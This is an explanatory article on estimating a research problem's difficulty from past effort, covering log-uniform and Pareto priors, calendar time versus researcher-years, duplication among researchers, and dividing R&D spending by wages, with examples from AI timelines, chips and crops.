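# Measuring how much research effort a problem has received, and what that implies about its difficulty

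## Why estimates of difficulty need a count of past effort

The difficulty of a research problem is the total effort people have put into it by the time they solve it. Nobody knows that total for an open problem, sometimes not even to the nearest power of ten, yet funders and researchers have to guess it when they choose what to work on. They have two counts of past effort to base their guess on: how much has already gone into the problem without success, and how much comparable problems took. Some people count effort in calendar years, others in researcher-years (one person doing research full time for one year), money, published papers or computation, and the answers can differ widely.

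In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the usual short calculation for estimating a problem's difficulty from past effort. He wrote the essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group that studied how to choose between causes.

### The threshold model

Cotton-Barratt considers problems that need solving only once, such as finding the answer to a question. He supposes that such a problem has a threshold, D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D units of effort on it, and not at all before. He contrasts these problems with proofreading, where no two pages are alike, but anyone who has proofread a few can say quite accurately how long a 100,000-word book will take. People facing a hard question have no comparable experience from which to estimate the effort it needs. Even splitting the question into parts may not help,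 since one part can hold nearly all the difficulty.

As D is unknown, one has to spread one's belief over its possible values. His rough test for deep ignorance is that there should be no tenfold range, from X to 10X, to which one gives more than a 30% chance of containing D. The simplest belief that can pass this test is a log-uniform prior. Choose a lower limit x, the least effort at which a solution is plausible, and an upper limit y, and give every doubling of effort between them the same chance of containing D. (To pass the 30% test, y must be at least about 2,000 times x.) Drawn on a logarithmic scale this belief is a flat box, and the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is the share of the box to the left of z:

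chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A log-uniform distribution, which looks like a box with vertical sides on a log scale, can be defended as an approximation to what people actually believe. Someone who is unsure of the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty will have a broad, smooth curve of belief, and a short stretch of such a curve is nearly flat. In the example he draws, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) also accepts the log-uniform shape as an approximation around the point where extra work would fall.

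Whole fields of research provide some support as well. If the difficulties of a field's problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold band holds about as many problems as the one below it and takes about ten times as much effort to clear, so every doubling of the field's total effort yields roughly the same number of solutions. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers working on all of them at once. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the return on a further unit fell by a factor of only 1.4 instead of the expected 2, because the field was running out of problems. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

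Now suppose that people have spent z units and failed, and that they would have recognised a success. They have learned that D is greater than z. The part of the box to the left of z goes, and what remains has to be rescaled so that it again adds up to one:

chance of success by z′, after failure up to z = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

The lower limit x has dropped out. For one small further step the formula becomes

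chance of success per further unit of effort = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

and the effort so far, z, sits in the denominator. Without a figure for z there is no estimate.

Somebody who cannot name an upper limit may prefer a Pareto distribution, a power law in which very large values remain fairly likely. It follows from starting with a prior that has no built-in scale and updating on the failure so far. The chance of success per further unit of effort is then α/z, where α sets how quickly the tail thins out, so the chance again falls as past effort z grows. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed this distribution when writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI's *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that they applied it to the time until people have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. When a reader asked whether the difficulties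 of any set of solved problems really follow a Pareto distribution, Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not been defending the choice. He prefers the box because most people can make a sensible guess at an upper limit, while few have any feeling for α.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers have spent z = 5,000 researcher-years on a problem without solving it, and a funder thinks that y = 1,000,000 would surely be enough. The ratio y/z is then 200, and the chance that the next doubling of effort, from 5,000 to 10,000, brings the solution is ln 2 / ln 200 = 0.693 / 5.298, or about 13%. The chance that one more researcher-year brings it is 1 / (5,000 × 5.298), or about 1 in 26,500. The chance of success reaches 50% only when total effort reaches the geometric mean of z and y, about 71,000 researcher-years, which is fourteen times the effort so far.

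A Pareto distribution with the same chance per researcher-year as the box has α = 0.19 and gives the next doubling of effort a 12% chance of success, so the choice between them hardly matters at this point. It matters more later, because the chance per doubling stays at 12% under the Pareto distribution however many doublings have failed, but rises under the box as effort nears the upper limit.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them deserves the trouble.

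| Effort so far (z) | Upper limit (y) | Chance in the next doubling | Chance per further researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 13% | 1 in 26,500 |
| 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 9% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 23% | 1 in 150,000 |

A tenfold error in the upper limit changes the chance per researcher-year by a factor of 1.4, while a tenfold error in past effort changes it by a factor of nearly 6. (The next doubling looks more promising in the last row because less of the box is left, but it takes 50,000 researcher-years instead of 5,000.) In a sequel, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt found the first result reassuring, since the upper limit is mostly guesswork and the logarithm limits the harm from bad guesses, but it does not protect against errors in the count of past effort in the same way.

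### Cumulative and yearly effort

The z of the formulas is cumulative effort, everything people have spent on the problem up to a given date. Statistics more often give the effort spent per year. If yearly effort R has grown at a steady rate f, the sequel's conversion is

z = R / (1 − 1/(1 + f)), or roughly R/f when f is small.

In another invented example, a field now spends 500 researcher-years a year and has grown by 10% a year. Its cumulative effort is 5,500 researcher-years, or 5,000 by the shortcut. A second field has had 50 researchers for a century, so its total is also 5,000. Under the model, both fields have about the same chance of success from their next doubling of cumulative effort, but the growing field will double its total in about seven years, while the static one will need another hundred. Using the growing field's yearly 500 in the formula instead of its cumulative 5,000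 would overstate the chance of success per researcher-year about sevenfold.

Yearly effort is useful for estimating the benefit of extra spending. If others will solve the problem eventually, an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward, by 1/R of a year when they are spending R dollars a year. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with fusion, using round numbers from 2014: $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year once it works, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times the present total. The estimated benefit of each extra dollar is then (0.5 × 1,000) / (5 × ln 100), or about $22. The formula divides by yearly spending, while cumulative spending enters only through the logarithm.

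### Solved and censored cases

A count also lets us compare a problem with earlier ones. If an earlier problem has been solved, the cumulative effort at the date of the solution is the closest available measure of its difficulty, D. If it is still unsolved, the count gives only a lower limit on D. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a medical trial ends with some of the patients still alive.

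Leaving out the censored cases makes problems look easier than they are, because the hardest ones are the most likely to remain unsolved. Treating the effort spent on these cases so far as their difficulty also makes problems look too easy. Estimating α from a very broad class of solved problems, as Cotton-Barratt suggests one might, would therefore make the tail look too thin.

A censored case can later become a solved one. Fermat's last theorem, which finm uses as an example of a problem whose difficulty nobody could have guessed at the outset, went unsolved for more than three centuries. A count of the work on it at any point in that time would have given only a lower limit on the effort needed to solve it.

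### What the model leaves out

The model treats all units of effort as alike and has a sharp threshold, although luck affects real research. Cotton-Barratt grants both points but says that allowing for them would not change his expectations by much. He promised a closer look and did not argue the matter there. He may be right, because when D is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, luck worth a factor of two hardly widens the range. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, describes the models as crude but easy to work with, a way to make rough estimates less daunting and a base for better models.

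*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) may offer one of the better models. In it, someone with a fixed budget of effort thinks of approaches of unknown quality and divides the budget among them. Only effort on a good approach can succeed, at a rate that depends on the problem's difficulty. A failure may therefore mean that the problem is hard or just that the approach was bad. So 5,000 researcher-years spent without success on one approach are weaker evidence of difficulty than the same 5,000 spread over fifty approaches. The threshold model cannot distinguish between these cases.

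Readers of Thomas Kwa's essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) discussed the same issue, using the example of a school student who had spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One reader thought her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, even if the problem looked really hard, because she might find a trick. Another replied that a student with no hints and no new material to learn would already have tried every tool she had, so a figure below 1% was reasonable. The log-uniform prior gives a chance above 1% unless its upper limit is astronomically high. But that prior is meant for people who know almost nothing about a problem, and the second reader claimed to know that the student had run out of tools to try.

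Such knowledge can overturn the assumption that each doubling of effort has an equal chance of success. Another commenter there gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, but it was obvious that going from $1 million to $2 million would achieve next to nothing and that going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well produce a vaccine. Cotton-Barratt allows for such cases. If part of a job is routine and certain to take 1,000 units, D cannot be below 1,000, and if a slow but sure method would take 100,000, a good deal of probability should go around that value. Success can also come in stages, and finm notes that a partial solution may have value of its own.

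The assumption that every problem has a solution causes more trouble. A reader of the Global Priorities Project essay asked how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. The reply was that the model assumes success is possible, so its result should be multiplied by p, the probability that it is. That is correct if p is up to date, but p should fall as failed effort accumulates. Take the earlier example with a lower limit of 50 researcher-years and an initial p of 80%, both invented. The chance of reaching 5,000 researcher-years without success was ln 200 / ln 20,000, or 53%, if the problem is soluble, and 100% if it is not. By Bayes' rule p is now 0.8 × 0.53 / (0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2), about 68%, and the next doubling of effort has a 9% chance of success instead of 13%. This update depends on the lower limit, which had dropped out of the formulas.

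### Rival units

This still leaves open which unit of effort to use. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. He calculated what this person should expect with effort measured in calendar years, then in researcher-years, then in the computation used for the largest AI system. Changing the unit alone could raise the forecast by a factor of two to four. Davidson had no direct figures on how fast the number of AI researchers had grown, so he estimated researcher-years from the growth in published papers. For the pace of a typical field, he used the number of effective researchers, defined as research spending divided by a wage for skilled workers. Others would give more weight to more productive researchers, or add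 the labour of AI systems to that of people.

People who agree on a unit can still disagree about what to count. Davidson mostly began his count in 1956, when AI's founding conference took place, but he also considered 1945, the date he gives for the first digital computer, and 1650, when philosophers began describing rational thought as a system of symbols. Work aimed at something else may later prove useful, and some of the work on a problem may be secret. A year of research may also achieve less than it once did, in which case researcher-years from 1960 and 2026 should not be added together without some adjustment.

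## Counting calendar years or researcher-years

The easiest way to measure the effort put into a problem is to count the years since people began working on it. The dates are usually on record, and nobody has to decide who belongs to the field. Counting researcher-years requires a headcount for every year and a rule for part-timers, and old figures on headcounts and part-time work are scarce. The extra work is worthwhile only if the number of researchers makes a real difference to progress.

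### The case for calendar time

Extra people cannot hurry every step of research. A clinical trial with five years of follow-up lasts at least five years however many doctors run it, and a theorem that depends on a lemma has to wait for the lemma. Amdahl's law, a rule from 1967 about parallel computing, puts a limit on the gain. If a share s of a job has to proceed in sequence, then n workers can do the job at most

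speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one. When s is 20%, ten workers are 3.6 times as fast as one worker, and ten thousand are not quite 5 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends the law to people working with AI, with the novel part of a task as the part that nobody can divide. It also draws on Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, by which the burden of communication grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950.

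Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) based their Pareto model in *Predicting AGI* on calendar time. The model predicts when the remaining path to AGI will become clear, which they compared to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway, some time before take-off.

They supported the Pareto shape in three ways. One is dimensional analysis: if the time t that people have already waited is the only relevant quantity anyone knows, the chance of success per year can only be a pure number divided by t, which is the α/t of the Pareto distribution. Another uses stable distributions, which keep their shape when one adds up independent draws from them. A wait that consists of many separate delays, a few of them enormous, tends towards such a distribution, and its tail follows a power law. They also appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has failed to happen in N trials a chance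 of 1/(N + 2) at the next. If success has a constant but unknown chance per year, a continuous version of the same reasoning leads to

chance of success within the next s years = 1 − (t/(t + s))^α

If t is 57, the years from 1956 to 2013, and α is 0.5, an invented value, the chance of success within ten years is 8%, although the median wait is another 171 years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 50 years (also invented) would put the ten-year chance below 0.1%. This difference explains the paper's conclusion, quoted by MIRI, that someone who believes the Pareto distribution should give much more weight to short-term strategies than someone who believes a less skewed one with the same median.

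The model gives implausible forecasts when people have not waited long. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that Laplace's rule would have given the founders of AI research in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Using trials of a day instead of a year would change these probabilities.

The starting date can also be less definite than it looks. People have tried to automate parts of their work since antiquity. If the count starts there, and every year has the same chance of success, then a year in ancient Rome was as likely to produce AGI as 2022. Davidson addressed this by weighting years in proportion to the world's population or its economic growth, which gives early years less weight. This is sensible, but weighting years by population is already a crude way of counting people instead of years.

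### Researchers and full-time equivalents

Counting calendar years leaves out how many people worked on a problem. A field of ten researchers that fails to solve a problem for fifty years has put in 500 researcher-years. A field of ten thousand would put in the same effort in under three weeks, but its failure would look like far weaker evidence of difficulty if we counted only calendar years.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to statistics on research and development (R&D), gives national statistical offices common rules for counting research staff. It defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks, normally under a researcher's supervision. Other supporting staff include craftsmen, secretaries and clerks who work on R&D projects or directly for them. The category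 depends on what someone does, whatever their title, degree or seniority. A manager who plans the scientific side of a project therefore counts as a researcher, and a doctoral student engaged in R&D usually does too. An accountant who works for a single research team counts as supporting staff, but one in the firm's general accounts office does not count.

Whether we count technicians as well as researchers matters when we compare fields. A laboratory with 10 researchers and 30 technicians contributes 10 researcher-years a year, strictly defined, but 40 person-years if we include the technicians. Including them would hardly change the count for a mathematics department.

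Many people do research for only part of their time. Leaving out everyone whose main job is something else gives too low a figure, and counting each of them as a whole person gives too high a one. The OECD therefore prefers full-time equivalents (FTEs) for international comparisons. An FTE is the working time a person actually spends on R&D, divided by the normal working time of a full-time employee. For a group, the formula is

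FTEs = full-time R&D staff + (hours that others spend on R&D / normal full-time hours)

A department might have 20 full-time researchers, 30 professors who give 40% of their time to research, and 10 part-timers. Each part-timer works 40% of normal hours for half the year and spends 60% of that time on research, so each counts as 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The department would have 60 people but only 20 + (30 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.12) = 33.2 FTEs.

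These figures cover all research, so a count for one problem also requires the share of research time spent on that problem. If a professor spends 40% of her time on research and a quarter of that on the problem, she contributes 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year. The OECD advises statisticians to check whether contributions below this level are large enough to include. A hundred people who each spend ten days a year on a problem contribute five researcher-years between them, but a strict cutoff at 0.1 FTE would exclude them all.

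Other conventions also lower the count. Nobody can exceed one FTE in a year, so a scientist who works 70 hours a week counts the same as a colleague who works standard hours. The statistics include volunteers only under strict conditions and mostly omit amateurs who work alone. This hardly matters for most modern fields, but it could matter a good deal for an old mathematical puzzle with a prize.

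### Working back from one year's headcount

Few fields have an FTE series that goes back to their beginning. Often there is only one recent headcount, r, and some idea of the growth rate, g, so people use Cotton-Barratt's shortcut and estimate total researcher-years as r/g. The shortcut is exact if the field has always grown continuously at a constant rate g, because it then had r·e^(−gt) researchers t years ago, and adding up all past years gives r/g.

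A field that has grown at a continuous 10% a year to 1,000 researchers has therefore accumulated 1,000 / 0.10 = 10,000 researcher-years. Half the total falls in the last seven years and 63% in the last ten. Work done more than fifty years ago makes up less than 1%, so a mistake about when such a field began has little effect on the total.

American research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). If growth was as steady before 1948, the shortcut implies that all American research up to 2014 equals about twenty years of work at the 2014 rate.

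Real fields have founding dates, slumps and booms. The invented histories below all end with 1,000 researchers, and the last column applies the shortcut to the current growth rate.

| History of the field | Actual researcher-years | r/g |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 10% from the distant past | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Began ten years ago with 368 people, then grew at 10% | 6,300 | 10,000 |
| 100 people for 60 years, then 23 years of growth at 10% | 15,000 | 10,000 |
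| Grew to 1,000 at 10%, collapsed, restarted with 100 and grew at 10% for 23 years | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| Growth of 10% until five years ago, then 40% | 3,500 | 2,500 |

In the last case, using the old growth rate of 10% would give 10,000, nearly three times too much. An early start makes the shortcut inaccurate when the field then stayed at a fair size for decades, because the shortcut assumes that the field shrinks towards zero as one goes back in time.

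If everyone stops work for ten years and the same number return, the calendar count rises by ten, but r/g still gives the right total as long as g excludes the pause. Including the pause lowers the estimate of g and makes the total too high. Suppose a field grew at 10% a year for twenty of the last thirty years and stopped work for the other ten. Comparing the headcounts at the start and end gives a growth rate of 6.7% a year, so r/g gives 15,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000.

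### Duplication among parallel researchers

The main objection to researcher-years is that people working at the same time duplicate effort. They try the same ideas, race for the same result and repeat unpublished failures. Kornish and Ulrich studied repetition in five sets of ideas for innovations, with 1,368 ideas in total. They attribute the repetition to people searching in parallel, who usually do not know what the others have found.

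Economists call this stepping on toes. They describe it with an exponent, λ, in a model that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. The rate of progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is the number of researchers (the model also has a term for the effect of past discoveries). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call λ the returns to scale in contemporaneous research effort. It is an elasticity, so 1% more researchers raise the rate of progress by λ%, with all else fixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls values below 1 a parallelisation penalty.

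If we apply the exponent to a single problem, each year contributes R^λ units of effort. These units are researcher-years when λ = 1 and calendar years when λ = 0, because every year then counts as one unit however many people worked in it. Most economists' estimates of λ lie between these two values. The next table shows 5,000 researcher-years spread in three ways.

| Schedule | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
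|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people for 100 years | 100 | 480 | 1,880 | 5,000 |
| 500 people for 10 years | 10 | 120 | 1,060 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 people for 1 year | 1 | 30 | 590 | 5,000 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75 and calls this conservative. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. The paper also cites work by Jones and John Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5. Many older studies found lower values. The estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), several of them from patent data, range from 0.10 to 0.85.

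Erdil and colleagues show why the range is so wide. They fitted the model to American productivity from 1948 to 2014 and got a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. They could not reject λ = 0 at the usual 5% level, so these data do not establish that the number of researchers affects productivity at all. The data don't favor calendar time either, because productivity and research input rose together so smoothly (correlation 0.974) that the 66 yearly observations are worth only about three for separating λ from the effect of accumulated knowledge.

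They got a clearer result with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed improvements on a shared network. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and could reject zero. However, they measured effort by the number of tests run each day, so the estimate may reflect the returns to computation more than to people. The volunteers may also have run more tests when progress looked promising, which would bias the estimate.

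Independent rediscovery seems rare, which is an argument for counting researcher-years, but the rediscovery rate leaves out duplicated failures. mattsclancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, puts the rate at roughly 2–3%. A λ of 0.75 implies a much larger loss: doubling the number of researchers would waste 16% of their combined effort, and a tenfold increase would waste 44%. Work on an unsolved problem consists largely of failures, and two groups who each spend a year on the same dead end may never publish anything that reveals it.

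Researchers working in parallel also help each other. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that sharing methods and results reduces how much work each contributor has to repeat. A field that publishes its results promptly, including failures, should therefore duplicate less work than one that keeps them private. No single λ will suit both fields.

Some of the apparent crowding may instead reflect a fall in researchers' average ability. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates from earnings data that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, as the profession grew and drew in people who would once have done other work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Ekerdt and Wu with the view that this decline explains about half of the apparent crowding. If so, a λ of 0.75 would rise to nearly 0.9. This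 strengthens the case for parallel work more than the case for using a raw headcount, which gives a less able newcomer the same weight as a veteran.

People who count researcher-years have a stronger answer when a field grows steadily. If the number of researchers has grown at a constant rate and will continue to do so, effort adjusted for duplication is proportional to cumulative researcher-years raised to the power λ. In Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform formula, λ then multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The chance that the next doubling of researcher-years brings success is therefore the same whether λ is 0.4 or 1, and can be estimated without knowing λ.

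The cancellation fails when growth changes or when we compare fields with different histories. A funder who plans to put 5,000 people on a problem for one year, because 50 people solved a similar one in a century, is assuming that λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, the one-year programme would supply less than a third of the effort that the earlier problem took.

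## Dividing research spending by researchers' wages

A headcount of researchers gives newcomers and veterans the same weight and leaves out the equipment they use. Economists often avoid both problems by dividing a year's research spending by a skilled worker's wage. This gives the number of effective researchers, meaning how many people the spending could have hired at that wage.

The method is best known from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the number of effective researchers with the rate of progress in various industries, products and firms, and concluded that progress per effective researcher had fallen sharply. That conclusion depends on how they measured effort, and the same measure can be used for the effort behind a single problem.

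### From a budget to a number of people

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure research spending for the United States as a whole by investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts. This is mainly R&D, but it also includes software, music, books and films. For computer chips, they add up the R&D budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment makers from around the world. For crops, they combine public and private spending, and for new drugs, they use a survey by the industry's trade association.

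Their wage is the average personal income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. For years before 1991, they used the nearest available series, which covers men with four or more years of college. They had no such series for the 1930s, so they assumed graduates' incomes moved in line with GDP per person.

They then divide each year's spending by the wage for the same year. Nintil, a blog that reworked their chip data, gives the figures for TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and the firms that supply its tools. In 1995 the group spent $81 million on R&D and the graduate wage was $48,450, which gives about 1,700 effective researchers. In 2015 it spent $1,263 million and the wage was $92,898, which gives about 13,600. Spending rose nearly sixteenfold, while the number of effective researchers rose eightfold.

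These figures are better at showing growth than at giving a true number of people. Average personal income is less than the cost of employing someone, because an employer also pays for benefits, offices and administration, so $1,263 million could not have hired 13,600 graduates. Bloom and colleagues mostly report increases since a base year, which are unaffected if the wage is too low by the same proportion every year. The error would distort a comparison between the total and a count of actual researcher-years on another problem.

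### Why economists use a wage

Adjusting research spending for consumer prices can make research effort appear to grow when no more people are doing research. Suppose a country becomes twice as productive, real wages double, and the country keeps devoting the same share of its income and workforce to research. Its inflation-adjusted research budget doubles, but dividing spending by the wage gives the same number of effective researchers as before.

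Bloom and colleagues derive this from a model in which spending produces technology:

yearly improvement in technology = α × R

where R is research spending in real terms and α is a constant. Dividing both sides by the level of technology, A, and then multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by the wage, w, gives

growth rate of technology = (α × w/A) × (R/w)

Research spending divided by researchers' wages, R/w, gives the number of effective researchers. In the model, wages rise in proportion to technology, A, so w/A stays constant and a constant number of effective researchers produces constant percentage growth. If growth stays the same while R/w rises, research productivity has fallen. Dividing the growth rate by R instead would show a fall even in an economy that fitted the model perfectly, because R grows with the economy.

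In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy gives an example in inflation-adjusted dollars. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000. Dividing spending by wages gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of each budget goes to pay, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years, but they share $10 million of equipment and materials in 1950 and $40 million in 2000.

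This suits a theory of growth, which concerns whether a constant number of people can keep technology improving by a constant percentage, since people in a richer economy naturally have better tools. It works less well for estimating the difficulty of one problem. If both groups worked on the same unsolved problem, the later one would probably get further in a year, even though a year of either group's work adds the same amount to the total. Correcting only for inflation would count the extra equipment, but it would also count the scientists' higher salaries as extra work.

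To get cumulative effort, one has to divide each year's spending by that year's wage before adding the years together. Clancy's two years contain 2,000 effective researcher-years. Adding the budgets first and dividing the $100 million total by the later wage would give only 1,250, because that wage undercounts the work of 1950 by three quarters. Over a long history, this mistake makes old problems look much less worked on than they were.

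### Pay and equipment in the same number

Dividing research spending by one reference wage weights people by their salaries. A researcher who earns three times the reference wage counts as three people, and a doctoral student who earns a quarter of it counts as a quarter. Bloom and colleagues regard this as an advantage over a headcount because if a field expands by hiring less able people, those people will earn less, and spending will rise more slowly than the number of staff.

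This is also their main reason for leaving out a penalty for duplication, which amounts to setting λ to 1. When they tried 0.75 as a check, the estimated annual decline in research productivity shrank from 5.3% to 4.1% for the American economy and from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips. However, combining effective researchers with a λ of 0.75 may correct for falling talent twice, since salaries already reflect it. The λ of nearly 0.9 that follows from Ekerdt and Wu's work would suit this measure better.

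Equipment and computing are in the total too. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion in a year when the reference wage is $200,000 (both figures invented). It has

$1,000,000,000 / $200,000 = 5,000 effective researchers.

If 70% of the money went on equipment and computing, $300 million was left for wages, enough for 1,500 people at the reference wage rather than 5,000. If the laboratory's staff also earned $600,000 each on average, there were only 500 of them, and treating 5,000 as a headcount would overstate their number by a factor of ten.

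Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories buy things other than labour, and they call the result a measure of the researchers that the spending could purchase. Their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) plots deflated American research spending since 1950 next to the number of full-time equivalent researchers, and the two lines are very similar. This is good evidence that the measure tracks the number of researchers in a whole economy, where one field buying more machines has little effect on the average, but it is much weaker evidence for a single field.

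### Which spending to include

The choice of which spending to count can affect the result more than the choice of wage. For chips, Bloom and colleagues had to guess how much of each company's R&D helped to fit more transistors on a chip. They used the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors, which for Intel fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Adjusting every firm's R&D this way gives an eightfold rise in effective researchers between 1971 and 2014. The rise is 18-fold in their baseline and 26-fold in a broader measure that includes all the R&D of specialised chip firms.

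The patent share is a doubtful guide in a case like Intel's, because a company can file many more patents on other subjects without moving any engineers away from chips. But counting the company's whole budget would include a good deal of work unrelated to transistor density. It would be more accurate to give a range for the research effort on this problem.

Following Intel alone would give a 347-fold rise, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and later became the largest spender. Any history of a field that starts from today's leading organisations has the same fault, since it leaves out the work of firms that shrank or closed. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including companies that few people now remember, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

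The measured growth of crop research also depends on which research is counted. Between 1969 and 2009, effective research on corn rose 23-fold if one counts only work on better seed, but 5.3-fold if one adds research on protecting the plants from weeds and pests. For cotton, the figures are 10.6-fold and 1.7-fold. Both kinds of research raise yields, so counting only seed research leaves out some of the relevant effort.

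### Other deflators

A deflator is what one divides spending by to make different years comparable. If one deflator grows one percentage point a year faster than another, effort measured with it grows about one point a year more slowly. Over four decades, this difference compounds to a factor of 1.5.

The economists suspected that graduates' incomes had risen too slowly to be a good deflator. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the pay of a graduate of constant ability rose faster than the series shows, and research effort grew more slowly than they had estimated. They therefore repeated the calculations with a wage that grew one percentage point a year faster, and again with GDP per person. For chips, they assumed a steady rate of progress, so in their results research productivity falls by the same factor as effort grows.

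| Deflator | Growth of chip research a year, 1971–2014 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 5.6% | 11-fold |
| Graduates' income, growing 1 point faster | 5.8% | 12-fold |
| Graduates' income | 6.8% | 18-fold |
| GDP deflator (approximate) | 7.4% | 24-fold |

The last row is an estimate. The GDP deflator measures the prices of everything an economy produces. It rises more slowly than GDP per person because it leaves out growth in real output per person, which was a little under 2% a year in this period. *Constructing a Price Deflator for R&D* reports that science policy analysts have long used the GDP deflator, and lists an index of education prices as another candidate.

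The choice hardly affects the conclusion that chip research grew enormously. It would matter to someone checking whether a present-day project had matched the effort behind an earlier one, because the highest figure in the table is more than twice the lowest.

Nintil's figures for TSMC and its suppliers allow a comparison with price indices. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the official American price index for R&D in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* tables.

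| Deflator | Rise in the deflator, 1995–2015 | Increase in measured effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.6-fold |
| R&D price index | 44% | 10.8-fold |
| Consumer prices | 55.5% | 10.0-fold |
| Graduates' income | 92% | 8.1-fold |

(Nintil gets 8.3 with consumer prices and concludes that they give roughly the same answer as wages. But that sum divides by 1.8, and inflation of 55.5% means dividing by 1.555.)

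The R&D price index is probably the worst of the three for counting effort, although it looks like the natural choice. It rose by only 2% between 1960 and 1967, when American salaries were climbing, so it cannot be tracking the cost of hiring scientists. National accountants treat research as an investment and intend the index to measure the price of the knowledge it produces. If researchers become more efficient, that price falls, and dividing spending by it makes their greater efficiency look like more effort.

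The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a price index for medical research to work out how much its budget must change to keep the same purchasing power, as its *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index* page explains. The index rose by 2.9% in 2010. At that rate it would rise by 77% in twenty years, and the TSMC group's effort would have grown 8.8-fold, not far from the result with graduates' incomes. However, a biomedical index may not suit chip firms, and it partly reflects administrative decisions. NIH's *Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI)* (2012) attributes part of the 2011 figure to a freeze on the salaries that the agency would pay investigators. Such a freeze slows the index's growth and so raises measured effort, even if scientists do the same work as before.

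One could also divide research spending by scientists' own average pay. If pay is the whole budget, this just gives the number of researchers. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers while their average salary rises from $100,000 to $150,000 and the graduate wage doubles from $50,000 to $100,000. Dividing by scientists' pay gives a doubling of effort. Dividing by the graduate wage gives a rise from only 2,000 to 3,000 effective researchers, because scientists now earn 1.5 times the graduate wage instead of twice. The graduate wage gives a better measure if scientists' relative pay fell because newcomers were less able, but it may not if their relative pay fell for some other reason.

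### Scarcity, relabelling and foreign salaries

Pay can change without any change in ability. If rival firms bid up the salaries of 100 specialists from $400,000 to $800,000, dividing their total pay by a reference wage of $200,000 gives 400 effective researchers instead of 200, even though the same people are doing the same work. The reference wage barely changes, because specialists are a tiny fraction of all graduates.

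High pay may show that research is valuable to a firm, but it doesn't necessarily show that the research took more effort. A firm may pay to keep someone away from a competitor, and a result can be worth more this year than last without having taken more effort. Bloom and colleagues' model allows for employers who pay workers less than they contribute, which has no effect on growth rates as long as the shortfall stays the same proportion of pay. A sudden bidding war changes that proportion. Nintil adds that pay is a poor guide to ability in universities, where a coasting academic may earn as much as a brilliant one, though it expects commercial pressure to bring pay and ability closer together in the chip industry. Salary weights are therefore more reliable for a long-run industrial series than for a university department or a field in the middle of a hiring boom.

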